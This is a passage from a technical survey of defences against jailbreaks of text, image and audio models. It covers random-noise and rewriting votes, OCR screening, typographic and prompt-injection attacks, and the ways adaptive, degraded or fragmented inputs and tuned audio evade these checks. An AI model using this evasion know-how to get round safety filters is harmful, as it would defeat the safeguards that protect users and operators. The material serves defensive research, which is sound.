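If most of the answers are harmful, the user receives a harmful answer. The defence therefore works only if the noise disrupts the attack in at least half the copies.

Replacing some of the characters in several copies of a prompt usually defeats an optimised suffix. An algorithm has tuned the suffix over many thousands of trials, so a few wrong characters can disable it, while the request before it stays readable and the model refuses. Without a defence, such suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. Robey and colleagues cut both figures below 1% by replacing characters in more than six copies of each prompt. With two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the figures were 13.9% and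 3.1%.

The vote amplifies whatever happens to a single copy. Suppose each copy independently gets a safe answer with probability α. With N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to N for even N.

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose which t copies get safe answers. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives 99.4% protection. An α of 0.3 gives only 15%, which is worse than answering one copy.

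Adding noise is much less effective against a scrambled request, because the harmful content is the wording itself and the attacker already relies on the model to understand it through misspellings. Changing a few more characters produces another scrambled version of the same request, much like the attacker's next attempt. Noise strong enough to hide the wording would also hide that of harmless prompts.

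The vote could still help, because altered prompts that succeed once seldom do so repeatedly. Hughes and colleagues found that successful text inputs worked again only about 30% of the time on average. Without any added noise, an input with exactly that chance would win a majority of ten votes about 5% of the time. But success rates vary widely between inputs, and one that worked 80% of the time would win about 97% of the time. The operator also pays for ten answers to each message the attacker sends.

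SmoothLLM makes answers to ordinary prompts less accurate. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues found that an attack they adapted to the defence did no better than the standard one. But Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) report in *AlcaTRAz* that later adaptive attacks mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against SmoothLLM and perplexity filters.

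### SemanticSmooth: voting on rewritten copies

SemanticSmooth, the defence that Ji and colleagues developed, keeps the vote but replaces the noise with rewriting. It works as follows:

1. A small trained network reads the prompt and chooses rewrites from a list of seven: correct the spelling, change the verbs to the past tense, use synonyms, translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat.
2. The language model rewrites several copies accordingly.
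3. The model answers each copy, and a judge marks the answers.
4. The system returns a random answer from the majority.

After training, the network tended to choose summaries for attacks and lighter changes, such as spelling correction, for harmless prompts. This preserved much more of the model's usefulness. On a test of how well it followed exact instructions, Vicuna scored 46.8% with no defence, 44.2% with SemanticSmooth and 18.7% with the version of SmoothLLM that replaces characters.

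Ji and colleagues also tested attacks run directly against the defended system. In one attack, another model repeatedly rewrites the request in fluent language. It succeeded on 76% of requests to undefended Vicuna and 34% with SemanticSmooth. With spelling correction alone, the attack still succeeded on 68% of requests, since fluent attacks contain few mistakes to correct.

For a scrambled request, the spelling correction and the paraphrase probably provide most of the benefit, because they put the request into words the model has learned to refuse. One reliable repair might then be as effective as several, with less computation. Voting protects against a single bad repair, but it doesn't help if the model fails to read the text in most of the copies.

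### Results on newer models

Like the early evaluations, those from 2026 tested attacks other than scrambled or misspelt text, but their results are less encouraging. In Pratap and colleagues' study, four of the six undefended models refused all 100 fluent jailbreaks, while Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 answered 56. The average success rate across all six models was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with SemanticSmooth.

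On Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the number of successful attacks from 24 to 38. The researchers suggest that the noise left the request understandable but disturbed the surface features that Phi-4 relied on when refusing. If this is right, the defence altered the prompt in roughly the way a Best-of-N attacker does. However, the increase could be chance, because it comes from only 100 prompts and was the largest among 30 comparisons.

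A related method hid 30% of the tokens and asked the model to fill them in before answering. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. The model could often reconstruct the harmful request from the remaining tokens. This ability works against the defence here, but a spelling repairer needs it too.

Reš and colleagues avoided generating multiple answers by learning a single rule for inserting punctuation at certain points in a prompt. An evolutionary algorithm started with random rules, kept those that made attacks fail and recombined them. They tested the final rule on 33 open models and 22 attack types, with a judge that scored answers from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). The share of answers to harmful requests that scored 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Scores for answers to short harmless questions fell slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35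 on a similar scale.

This is a large improvement for one simple change, but more than a quarter of the attacks still produced severe answers. The researchers did not compare their rule with random punctuation, so learning the rule may have contributed little. They also did not test attackers who know the rule. An operator who adds such a layer should also screen the punctuated text.

### Dyslexic users, second-language writers, names and code

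None of these evaluations measured the effect on dyslexic people or people writing in a second language, but the way the methods work suggests that both groups would have more trouble than other users. Jain and colleagues note that grammar mistakes raise perplexity, so a strict perplexity filter would probably reject these users' prompts more often while accepting fluently written attacks.

Good repair could help dyslexic users by giving the model clearer text. The sorted key won't help much, however, because many real misspellings change the letters themselves. Writing "enuff" for "enough", for example, changes both the length and the last letter. A language model would usually recognise the word from its sound and context.

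People writing in a second language often borrow words from their first. A German speaker might ask for "a Rezept for onion soup", using the German word for "recipe". An English corrector limited to two edits could change it to "receipt", "recent" or "repent", but "recipe" is three edits away. A multilingual model would probably get this right, but it might also translate a word the user wanted to keep.

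Names need protection from spelling correction because they are often missing from dictionaries, especially foreign ones. The service could leave capitalised words alone, but this fails if an attacker capitalises letters at random. A safer option is to give the guard two versions of the text, one with the doubtful words corrected and one with them unchanged.

Program code should normally reach the answering model without spelling repair, which can break it. In Python, for example, changing `form = load()` to `from = load()` causes an error because `from` is a reserved word. The guard should still check a repaired copy of any comments and quoted text, because attackers could easily put a scrambled request in code that was exempt from screening.

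For ordinary messages, the service can choose between sending the model the raw text or the repaired text based on how many words the repair changed. If it changed one or two, the service can send the raw text, which carries little risk and preserves what the user wrote. If it changed most of the words, the model should receive the repaired text, and the service can show that version to the user. A user whose "Brian" has become "brain" can then correct it before relying on the answer.

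## Screening images that contain text

A spelling corrector can only correct text stored as characters. If a user sends the soup request as a photograph, the service must first find and read the words in the picture.

### Harmful requests and misleading labels

Text in images causes two problems that need different defences. A user may write a harmful request in an image to get it past filters that only check typed messages. The service then has to find the request and judge it as if the user had typed it. Text can also mislead a model about what an image shows. If someone sticks a note reading "ice cream" on a bowl of onion soup and a user asks what the bowl contains, a model may answer that it contains ice cream. The question is innocent, so the model should answer it correctly rather than refuse.

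Researchers call both misleading labels and harmful requests in images typographic attacks, but good results against the labels are weak evidence that a defence will stop the requests. Instructions planted in a scene, such as a sign that sends a model the wrong way to the exit, are a form of prompt injection. They are closer to misleading labels than to harmful requests, because the user did not write them. Cisco lists places where AI agents can encounter such text, including web adverts, photographed receipts and the surroundings of devices with cameras.

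A service can't simply block every image that contains text, because such images are too common. Wang, Zhao and Larson's *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) cites an estimate that half the images in LAION2B, a widely used collection from the web, contain text.

### From upload to decision

A service that accepts images can screen them in six steps:

1. Convert the image to the size and format that the model will receive.
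2. Find the regions that contain text.
3. Read each region by optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into characters.
4. Join the fragments from all regions and all images.
5. Clean the joined text and screen it together with the typed prompt.
6. Pass the image, mask part of it or reject it.

The conversion comes first because an image can look harmless at full size but show different text once software shrinks it, as Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates.

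Small OCR programs are good enough for much of this work. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) reports that its program scored 83.2% accuracy in recognising text and 86.2% for finding it. The program also invented text less often than Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model about 6,800 times its size. Invented text can make a harmless picture look suspicious. An accuracy of 83.2% still leaves many errors, so the transcript needs the same cleaning and spelling repair as a typed message.

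Fragments of text need to be joined and screened together because each piece of a request may look harmless alone. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests, includes harmful requests with one part in the image and the rest in the typed prompt. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that requests split across several images also got past models' safety checks, and calls for defences against fragmented inputs. A service should therefore keep the text of earlier images in a conversation and screen it together with the text of each new image.

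The right order of the fragments is often unclear. Five fragments can be ordered in 120 ways, and a filter that looks for a fixed phrase will find it in only some of them. A guard model can probably interpret an unordered list. Joining unrelated text also creates false alarms, such as when a user uploads a knife shop's receipt and a letter from a school and the combined text is flagged as a threat.

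A guard has to check the typed prompt and the image together because each can change the meaning of the other. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) pairs one harmless typed question with different images and shows that the words in the picture determine whether the whole request is safe. The prompt can also make a threatening image harmless, as when a user uploads a photograph of a threatening letter and asks how to report it to the police. A guard that reads only the transcript of the letter would wrongly block this request. The guard in *Blind, Not Weak* likewise blocked most harmless inputs once it could read the text in images.

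### Pass, mask or reject

Rejection is the right response when the text is a harmful request, because masking it would leave the model with a picture but no request to answer. Masking suits stray text that the user doesn't need.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tests masking against planted instructions in pictures taken with smart glasses. Its defence, TaCo-Guard, finds text with an OCR program and has a language model score each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. TaCo-Guard blurs every piece that scores above 0.7 and gives the blurred picture to the model being protected. Printed signs with false directions misled Qwen3-VL-235B in every case without the defence and in 11.5% of cases with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the defence reduced the rate from 53.8% to 7.6%.

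These results are promising but rough. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/26, so each test probably used only about 26 pictures. The researchers describe the defence as a prototype and warn that blurring too much could remove useful information. A real exit sign is also an instruction, and blurring it would leave the user worse off.

Masking works only if the model receives the masked image instead of the original. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested a defence that gave the model a filtered transcript alongside the original image, and injected text still succeeded in 19% to 46% of cases.

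### Where OCR fails

Some text-recognition programs read unusual fonts very poorly. *FontUse* (2026) measured character error rates on 100 images with highly stylised lettering. This rate is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the true text. It was 71.9% for Tesseract, 36.2% for EasyOCR, 12.4% for PaddleOCR and 3.8% for olmOCR-7B, a much larger model.

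*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) covers other kinds of damage. It compared 18 distortions, each adjusted to have about the same overall effect on the picture. Six models answered 100 questions about text in the images. These were ordinary questions that a user might ask about a document, not attacks.

| Distortion | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.1% |
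| Blur like that of frosted glass | 44.5% |
| Motion blur | 29.2% |
| Slight rotation | 14.2% |
| Random noise | 11.9% |
| Changed brightness | 5.8% |
| Changed contrast | 4.4% |

Pixelation makes text hardest to read because it merges the strokes of a letter. Small text has the same problem because each letter covers few pixels.

Lower contrast did little harm in that test, but an OCR program may still miss very faint text. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector of planted instructions in screenshots, swaps light and dark before reading to make such text stand out. A service can do this with little computation by reading both the original image and a copy with the light and dark swapped.

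Software can detect which way up a page is and turn it upright. *Seeing Straight* (2025) describes a program that does this and reports that its mistakes came mainly from wide margins and off-centre text. Best-of-N images may cause the same mistakes because their text starts in the upper left quarter.

Overlap is harder to correct because the program has to assign each stroke to a letter. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) found that programs that scored well on standard tests did clearly worse on realistic business documents, including pages with watermarks and decorated text.

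Different programs also fail on different images. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a test on the script used for Hindi, blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.6% to 111.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because a program can output more characters than the image contains. Blur barely affected EasyOCR's accuracy, but EasyOCR did badly on the stylised fonts in *FontUse*. A service can therefore catch text that one program misreads by running a second, unrelated program and screening both transcripts.

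An image may be harmful even if its transcript is empty or garbled. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) sent LLaVA, an older model, images containing harmful requests that it could not transcribe. When they matched the model's internal image vectors to the nearest words in its vocabulary, they found relevant words such as "illegal" and "method". If the software detects text in an image but can't read it, the service should flag the image for closer screening.

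### Font size, blur and rotation

Changes that stop an OCR program from reading text can also stop the model from understanding a request. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg measured this for harmful requests in *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026). They drew 1,000 jailbreak prompts as black text on white squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, in twelve font sizes, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. They switched off the cloud provider's filters and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

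The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The researchers ran the unaltered 20-pixel images twice, once in each half of the study.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 20 pixels, first run | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
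| 20 pixels, second run | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| 20 pixels, rotated by 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| 20 pixels, moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| 20 pixels, heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Success rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels, where the models begin to read the text reliably, and then levels off. The two runs at 20 pixels differ by up to 4.8 percentage points, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little. Claude's rate falls by half under rotation in Balakrishnan and colleagues' figures, although they describe both GPT-4o and Claude as relatively stable.

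Requests were much less effective on GPT-4o and Claude when presented as images of text than when typed, but the format made little difference on Qwen3-VL. An operator therefore can't use one model's vulnerability to text in images to predict another's.

The study also looked for a way to predict these rates without querying the models. It used embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a vector so that similar contents get similar vectors. Balakrishnan and colleagues scaled the vectors for each prompt and its image to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

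d = ‖image vector − text vector‖

For vectors of length 1, the distance d satisfies d² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so a smaller distance means that the image and the typed prompt are more alike. With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, so cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.41.

Across the twelve font sizes, distance and success correlated at between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The smallest sizes probably account for most of this. From 10 to 28 pixels, the JinaCLIP distance fell from 1.192 to 1.090, but the success rate against Claude also fell, from 21.6% to 18.0%. The distance seems to show whether models can read the text, but is little help in predicting which legible requests will succeed. A defender could use it to find images that contain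 readable text, but not to decide which ones are dangerous.

### When harder reading weakens refusals

Other evidence suggests that poor legibility can also help an attacker. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests in images at various resolutions. All ten models they tested gave more harmful answers when the requests were in moderately degraded but legible images than when they were typed as text. They suggest that deciphering the words leaves the model with less capacity to judge them. In one model, internal signs of harmful content appeared at later layers for degraded images than for clear ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

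On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Song and colleagues found that typed requests succeeded 0% of the time and requests in images 42.9%, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues found typed requests more effective on the same model. The two studies used different jailbreak prompts, and Song and colleagues report results at the resolution where each model did worst. They also placed their requests within a role-play. Without it, the success rate for degraded images on Qwen3-VL fell from 67.4% to 11.7%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a service that blurs or shrinks images as a precaution could make some requests more dangerous.

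Song and colleagues also tried telling the model to transcribe the image, judge whether the transcript was harmful, and only then answer or refuse. This cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 67.4% to 4%. On 300 harmless document questions, three models made no false refusals and gave better answers. The answers were about twice as long, which adds cost and delay.

In that test, a separate OCR program read only 67.7% of the characters in the degraded images, while Qwen3-VL read about 96%. A service may therefore get a better transcript from the model it is protecting than from an OCR program like this one. Preferably, the service should have the model transcribe the image in a separate step, then pass the text to an independent guard. A model that transcribes, judges and answers in one response could follow an instruction in the image before judging it.

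### Two texts in one image

People and models may read different words in the same picture. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 images, each with two overlaid texts, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. The study measured only plain reading and included no harmful requests or misleading labels.

Ten people and six recent models, from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families, wrote down what they could read. The table gives the share of texts that they transcribed exactly.

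| Reader | Image size | Outlined text | Shaded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Models | 512 × 512 pixels | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% |
| People | 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 93.7–100% |

People read both the outlined and the shaded text correctly in 96.0% of the larger images, while the models read almost only the outlined text. Shrinking the images erased the thin outlines, and the models then read the shaded text about as well as people did.

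An image can contain two texts that are legible at different sizes, so a human reviewer may object to words that the model never read. The more serious risk for a defender is that resizing changes which text the model reads. Transcribing each image at several sizes would reveal both texts, and the service can treat a disagreement between the transcripts as a warning sign.

Telling the models that a second text was present did not help them read it. The two Gemini models then returned nearly two texts per image on average, but the second was almost always wrong and often unrelated to the real one. Telling a model to search for hidden text could therefore lead a service to reject images because of words that aren't there.

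The study used a single font style and only ten people, so the exact figures may not hold for other kinds of overlapping text. İncidelen and colleagues point out that stamps, watermarks and old documents also put one text over another, so ordinary users could be affected too.

### QuISE: replacing text and comparing answers

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) address only misleading labels. They first altered the misleading text in 600 images and asked two models questions about what the images showed. The models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly when the text was unaltered. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy to 64.6% on average. Changing its meaning, such as by deleting it or replacing it with nonsense, raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on images without the misleading text.

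Their defence therefore changes the meaning of the text. It works with any model that answers questions about images, because it needs no access to the model's internals:

1. The model answers the user's question about the original image.
2. The model lists the text in the image, and an OCR program locates it.
3. The model selects the text that might influence its answer.
4. The software makes two edited images, replacing the selected text with different words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
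5. The model answers the question for both edited images.
6. If the two answers agree and neither is a refusal, the user receives that answer. Otherwise, the user receives the answer to the original image.

In the soup example, QuISE might change "ice cream" to "theory" in one copy and "method" in the other. The model would probably answer "soup" both times, and the user would receive that answer. If the user instead asks for the price on a menu, the edited copies no longer show the price, so the two answers will usually differ and the user receives the original answer.

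Lu and colleagues tested four models on 8,558 images with misleading text. The recovery rate is the share of text-induced errors that QuISE corrected, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it made wrong.

| Model | Correct without defence | Correct with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
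| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

Asking the models to inspect the image for suspicious text before answering recovered only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors and did more harm.

The low harm rates understate how much QuISE reduces performance when a user needs the text, because they come from images with misleading labels, where the correct answer rarely depends on the words. On ordinary questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its normal performance, presumably because it sometimes gave the same wrong answer for both edited copies. With a single edited copy and no comparison, it kept about 40%, so the agreement check prevents much of the loss. On 9,006 questions about aircraft, food and other objects that needed no reading, QuISE never turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

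QuISE also needs at least three answers per question, plus several calls to find and replace the text. It would not stop a harmful request in an image. If the model refused to answer the edited copies or gave two different replies, the user would receive the answer to the original image, and that answer might be harmful.

### Dyslexify: switching off the parts that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, also address misleading labels, but they alter the model rather than the image. They worked on CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. In CLIP's image encoder, components called attention heads copy information from the image patches into one extra token, which summarises the whole picture. Hufe and colleagues found that a few heads in the later layers carry most of the information about written words.

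To find them, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by where its attention went:

T = sum over all images of (attention on patches with text ÷ attention on all patches)

They then went through the heads from the highest score down, switching off each one if this made the model more accurate on images with misleading labels. The search stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had not helped. In the final models, 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads no longer passed anything to the summary token.

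Accuracy rose by 16.74 to 22.06 percentage points across five sizes of CLIP on a test with 100 kinds of object and misleading text labels added to the images. The largest gain was from 46.7% to 68.8%. On the same test without added text, no model lost more than 0.66 points.

Switching off these heads requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't do it. It also makes the model worse at reading text for every user. On a test of reading single words, the altered models scored 8 to 30 points lower than the originals, and the smallest model's score fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. This makes them unsuitable for systems that read invoices or menus. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models for safety-critical uses that don't depend on reading. In one test on photographs of skin lesions, misleading labels cut a diagnostic model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%,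 and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues also compared their method, Dyslexify, with finding text by OCR and blurring it. Blurring did better on misleading labels at every model size, scoring 79.6% to Dyslexify's 68.8% in one case, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. The added text was in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial, which OCR programs find easily, so the advantage would probably shrink with unusual fonts. Blurring also takes time on every image, while Dyslexify needs to run only once per model.

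Chat models pose a further difficulty because many use the patch tokens as well as the summary, and text in the image can reach the language model through those tokens. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that text enters newer models about halfway through the layers in Qwen models and within the first quarter in Phi-4 and InternVL. A similar defence may therefore be possible for chat models, but developers would have to locate the right layers for each design, and the defended model would still be poor at reading text.

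### What resizing, blurring and compression remove

Simple image transformations became popular as a defence against an older kind of attack. From 2013 onwards, researchers showed that barely visible changes to many pixels could make a model mislabel an image. Ren and colleagues recount that one such image, described in 2023, got several models to answer harmful requests. These changes are fragile because they depend on exact pixel values. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and resizing recalculates every pixel.

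In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), mild compression, blur or resizing cut the success rate of one pixel-level attack from 92% to between 6% and 10%, but adding faint noise left it at 91%.

Other pixel patterns survive resizing and compression much better. *PrivMark* (2026) describes patterns that people add to their own photographs to stop models from extracting private information. Shrinking the image by a tenth left 96% of this protective effect. JPEG compression left 84% at quality 90 and 49% at quality 50, which visibly damaged the picture. An attacker's pattern could be equally durable, so a defender can't rely on compression alone.

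Legible text survives any treatment that keeps the image useful. Readable letters are made of the same kinds of edges and shapes as the objects in the picture, so a blur that erases them also erases other details of that size. Shrinking an image may remove small text, but large text remains. In the April study, moderate blur lowered the success rate of harmful requests on Mistral Large 3 by only one percentage point. Heavy blur still left it at 26.7%, and few users could work with images that blurred.

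Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that, in later work by the Cisco researchers, subtle pixel changes helped models read degraded text and evaded simple image filters. GPT-4o's safety training caught most of the requests that became legible this way.

If a service transforms images, it should do so the same way every time. Converting all images to one size and format removes some of the variation that Best-of-N attacks depend on. Some defences instead make random changes, such as the random resizing and padding described in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026). These can disrupt pixel patterns, but they also turn every repeat of an image into a new attempt, so a Best-of-N attacker doesn't need to alter it.

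A service should also test its image checks on harmless text that looks as odd as the attacks. *SelfGuard* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak detector, varied the fonts, sizes and colours of harmful requests in images and partly covered the text, then did the same to harmless prompts. Without such a comparison, a detector could score well by flagging every image with unusual lettering, including party invitations and shop signs.

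## Screening speech and other audio

Speech is harder to separate from other sounds than text is from the rest of a picture. Letters in a picture usually stand apart from most of the background, so software can often find and read them. In a recording, a voice, background music and a passing car add up to a single list of air-pressure measurements, and software has to estimate how much of each measurement comes from the voice.

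### From recording to decision

A service can screen a recording in six steps:

| Step | What it can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode the file and resample it to the model's rate | One common format | Frequencies that the file never contained |
| 2. Level the loudness | Normal volume, if the file kept enough detail | Anything that rounding or clipping removed |
| 3. Estimate speed and pitch, and correct them | Roughly normal speech | The speaker's true speed and pitch, which remain a guess |
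| 4. Reduce noise | A clearer voice over steady noise | Speech that the noise covered |
| 5. Transcribe | The wording, in many cases | Tone, emotion and any misheard words |
| 6. Screen the transcript and the sound | Nothing, since this step only judges | |

The first step should also split long recordings, just as a text pipeline splits long messages. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that classifies speech directly from the sound and pads or cuts every recording to 30 seconds, so it would miss speech in the part cut from a longer recording. In a stereo file, a guard that processes only one channel would likewise miss speech on the other. Giving the guard and the model the same converted file is safest.

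The transcript from the fifth step needs the same cleaning as a typed message. Speech recognisers can also invent words. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) report in *I am bad* that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, transcribed a silent recording as "you". Checking separately whether the recording contains speech would prevent some of these errors.

### The soup request at double speed

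Suppose a user sends the soup request as a 1.25-second recording with music behind it. The first step produces a list of 20,000 numbers, at 16,000 measurements per second. The largest is 1,600, about a twentieth of the maximum possible value, so the second step multiplies them all by ten. This amplifies the music as much as the voice, so the voice stands out no better than before.

The software then counts the peaks in loudness to estimate the number of syllables. "Please send me the recipe for onion soup" has 11 syllables, and the recording runs at 8.8 per second. English speakers usually produce four or five per second in conversation, so the recording is probably at about double speed.

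The pitch is harder to interpret. A voice at 220 hertz (vibrations per second) could be a woman's voice sped up with software that preserves pitch, or a man's 110-hertz voice played back twice as fast, since doubling the playback speed doubles every frequency. The service can make a slowed copy for each possibility and transcribe both.

If the voice is the man's, the recording may have lost some of its sound. A file with 16,000 measurements per second can hold frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. Double speed moves everything above 4,000 hertz past that limit, including much of the hiss in an "s". The recogniser will probably still write "soup" because the word follows "onion", but in a less predictable sentence it might produce another word. If the user's file has a higher rate, the service can avoid this loss by slowing the recording before resampling it.

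The fourth step weakens the music but may also weaken quiet consonants, so the service should transcribe the recording both with and without noise reduction. Ideally, at least one transcript contains the original request, and the guard passes it as harmless.

Levelling works here because the recording is only moderately quiet, but it fails at the extremes of the Best-of-N volume range. The table shows what happens to four measurements in a 16-bit file, a common format that stores whole numbers up to 32,767, when someone changes the volume by a factor of 1,000 and the service changes it back.

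| Original | Quiet copy | Quiet copy, levelled | Loud copy | Loud copy, levelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,400 | 12 | 12,000 | 32,767 | 33 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 32,767 | 33 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20 |
| −450 | 0 | 0 | −32,768 | −33 |

The quiet copy has only about 33 levels left on each side of zero, so it loses the three smaller measurements. In the loud copy, clipping turns 12,400 and 300 into the same number. But clipped speech may still be understandable because the sound crosses zero at the same moments as before, so the service should still try to transcribe it.

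### What a transcript misses

A guard that reads transcripts can fail because the speech recogniser can't make out the words. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *JALMBench*, which tested 12 audio models against eight kinds of attack. They wanted to run a text filter on the inputs, but a basic recogniser could not accurately transcribe some of the recordings with added noise or altered speed or pitch, so they filtered only the models' answers.

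That helped less than they might have hoped. Llama Guard 3 cut the average success rate across plain harmful requests and all eight attacks from 53.7% to 35.7%. Against Best-of-N with up to 600 altered recordings per request, it cut the rate from 88.9% to 72.9%. (The column headings in their summary of defences seem to be out of order, so these last two figures follow the order of their detailed results.)

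An accurate transcript can also fail to reveal an attack. Gupta and colleagues tuned recordings by computer until SALMONN, an older open model, gave harmful answers to typed requests that it had refused. Some of the tuned recordings produced hateful transcripts, which a text filter might catch. But when the researchers limited how much the tuning could change the sound, Whisper transcribed the recordings exactly as before. In one, a boy asked for the highest mountain in the world. These recordings still drew harmful answers to between 7% and 40% of requests.

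The harmful requests in that study were typed, so a guard that read the typed message could have caught them, and a transcript of the recording would not have helped.

This is a reason to screen the sound as well. VoiceSHIELD, a guard from Ranjan and colleagues, uses Whisper's encoder to turn the recording into a series of vectors, averages them over time, and uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that the speech is malicious. In the developers' own test, it missed 7 of 300 malicious recordings and flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. Because of the averaging, one harmful sentence in a long, otherwise innocent recording may have little effect on the result.

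### An older method: comparing two transcripts

Before chatbots could take spoken input, researchers worried about attacks on speech recognisers themselves. Small changes to a recording could make a recogniser write down a sentence of the attacker's choice, while people heard hardly anything unusual. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector on the observation that such changes are fragile. It transcribes the recording x and a transformed copy g(x), and flags the recording if

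d(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

Here C is the recogniser and t is a threshold. The difference d is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An ordinary recording might give "onion soup" before the transformation and "onions soup" after it, a difference of 1/11, or about 0.09. A manipulated recording might give "onion soup" and "call a taxi", a difference close to 1.

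An attacker who knows how a defence transforms audio can tune a recording to survive it. Hussain and colleagues found that simple compression and filtering held up worse against such attackers than two methods that rebuild the speech from a compact description of how it sounds. They also note that a later attack always fooled an earlier detector, which compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript.

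WaveGuard's test will often miss requests that someone has only sped up or shifted in pitch, because the words are in the recording and the recogniser produces the same transcript both times. Disagreement between the transcripts is still worth logging as a sign that the transcription may be unreliable.

### Compression, filters and added noise

Formats such as MP3 and AAC save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear, which makes them an obvious defence against tuned noise. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats and, separately, the addition of random noise. When the attacker controlled the whole recording, the defences lowered the attack's success rate, with added noise helping most, but the rate stayed above 20%. When the attacker could only play a sound after the user had finished speaking, the rate stayed above 90% with each of the three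 defences.

The second result is less alarming than it looks, because an attack of that kind counted as successful if the model gave a fixed, rude refusal to a harmless question. It still shows that compression has limits, since any format that keeps speech intelligible will keep spoken instructions too. Chen and colleagues note that some of the spoken instructions in these sounds worked without any tuned noise.

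Gupta and colleagues tried other simple treatments on nine of their tuned recordings, which succeeded on 30.0% of requests on average when left alone.

| Treatment | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Removing very high and very low frequencies | 31.5% |
| Silencing short stretches | 22.8% |
| Noise reduction | 20.6% |
| Playing the sound aloud and recording it with a phone | 12.8% |

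The averages hide large differences between recordings. Noise reduction cut one recording's success rate by 28.3 percentage points and raised another's by 5. Removing high and low frequencies raised one by 16.7 points. The rates appear to come from about 60 requests per recording, so a change of a few points represents only two or three answers, but the larger changes are harder to attribute to chance. A service can't easily re-record its users, though it could imitate the effect of re-recording in software. Attackers can prepare for re-recording too. Chen and colleagues report that recordings tuned with simulated room echoes still worked when played through a loudspeaker.

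Adding noise can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, untuned random noise led SALMONN to give harmful answers to 8% of requests it normally refused. SALMONN is just one old model, but operators should test whether added noise makes their own models refuse less often.

### Tuned noise and ordinary variation

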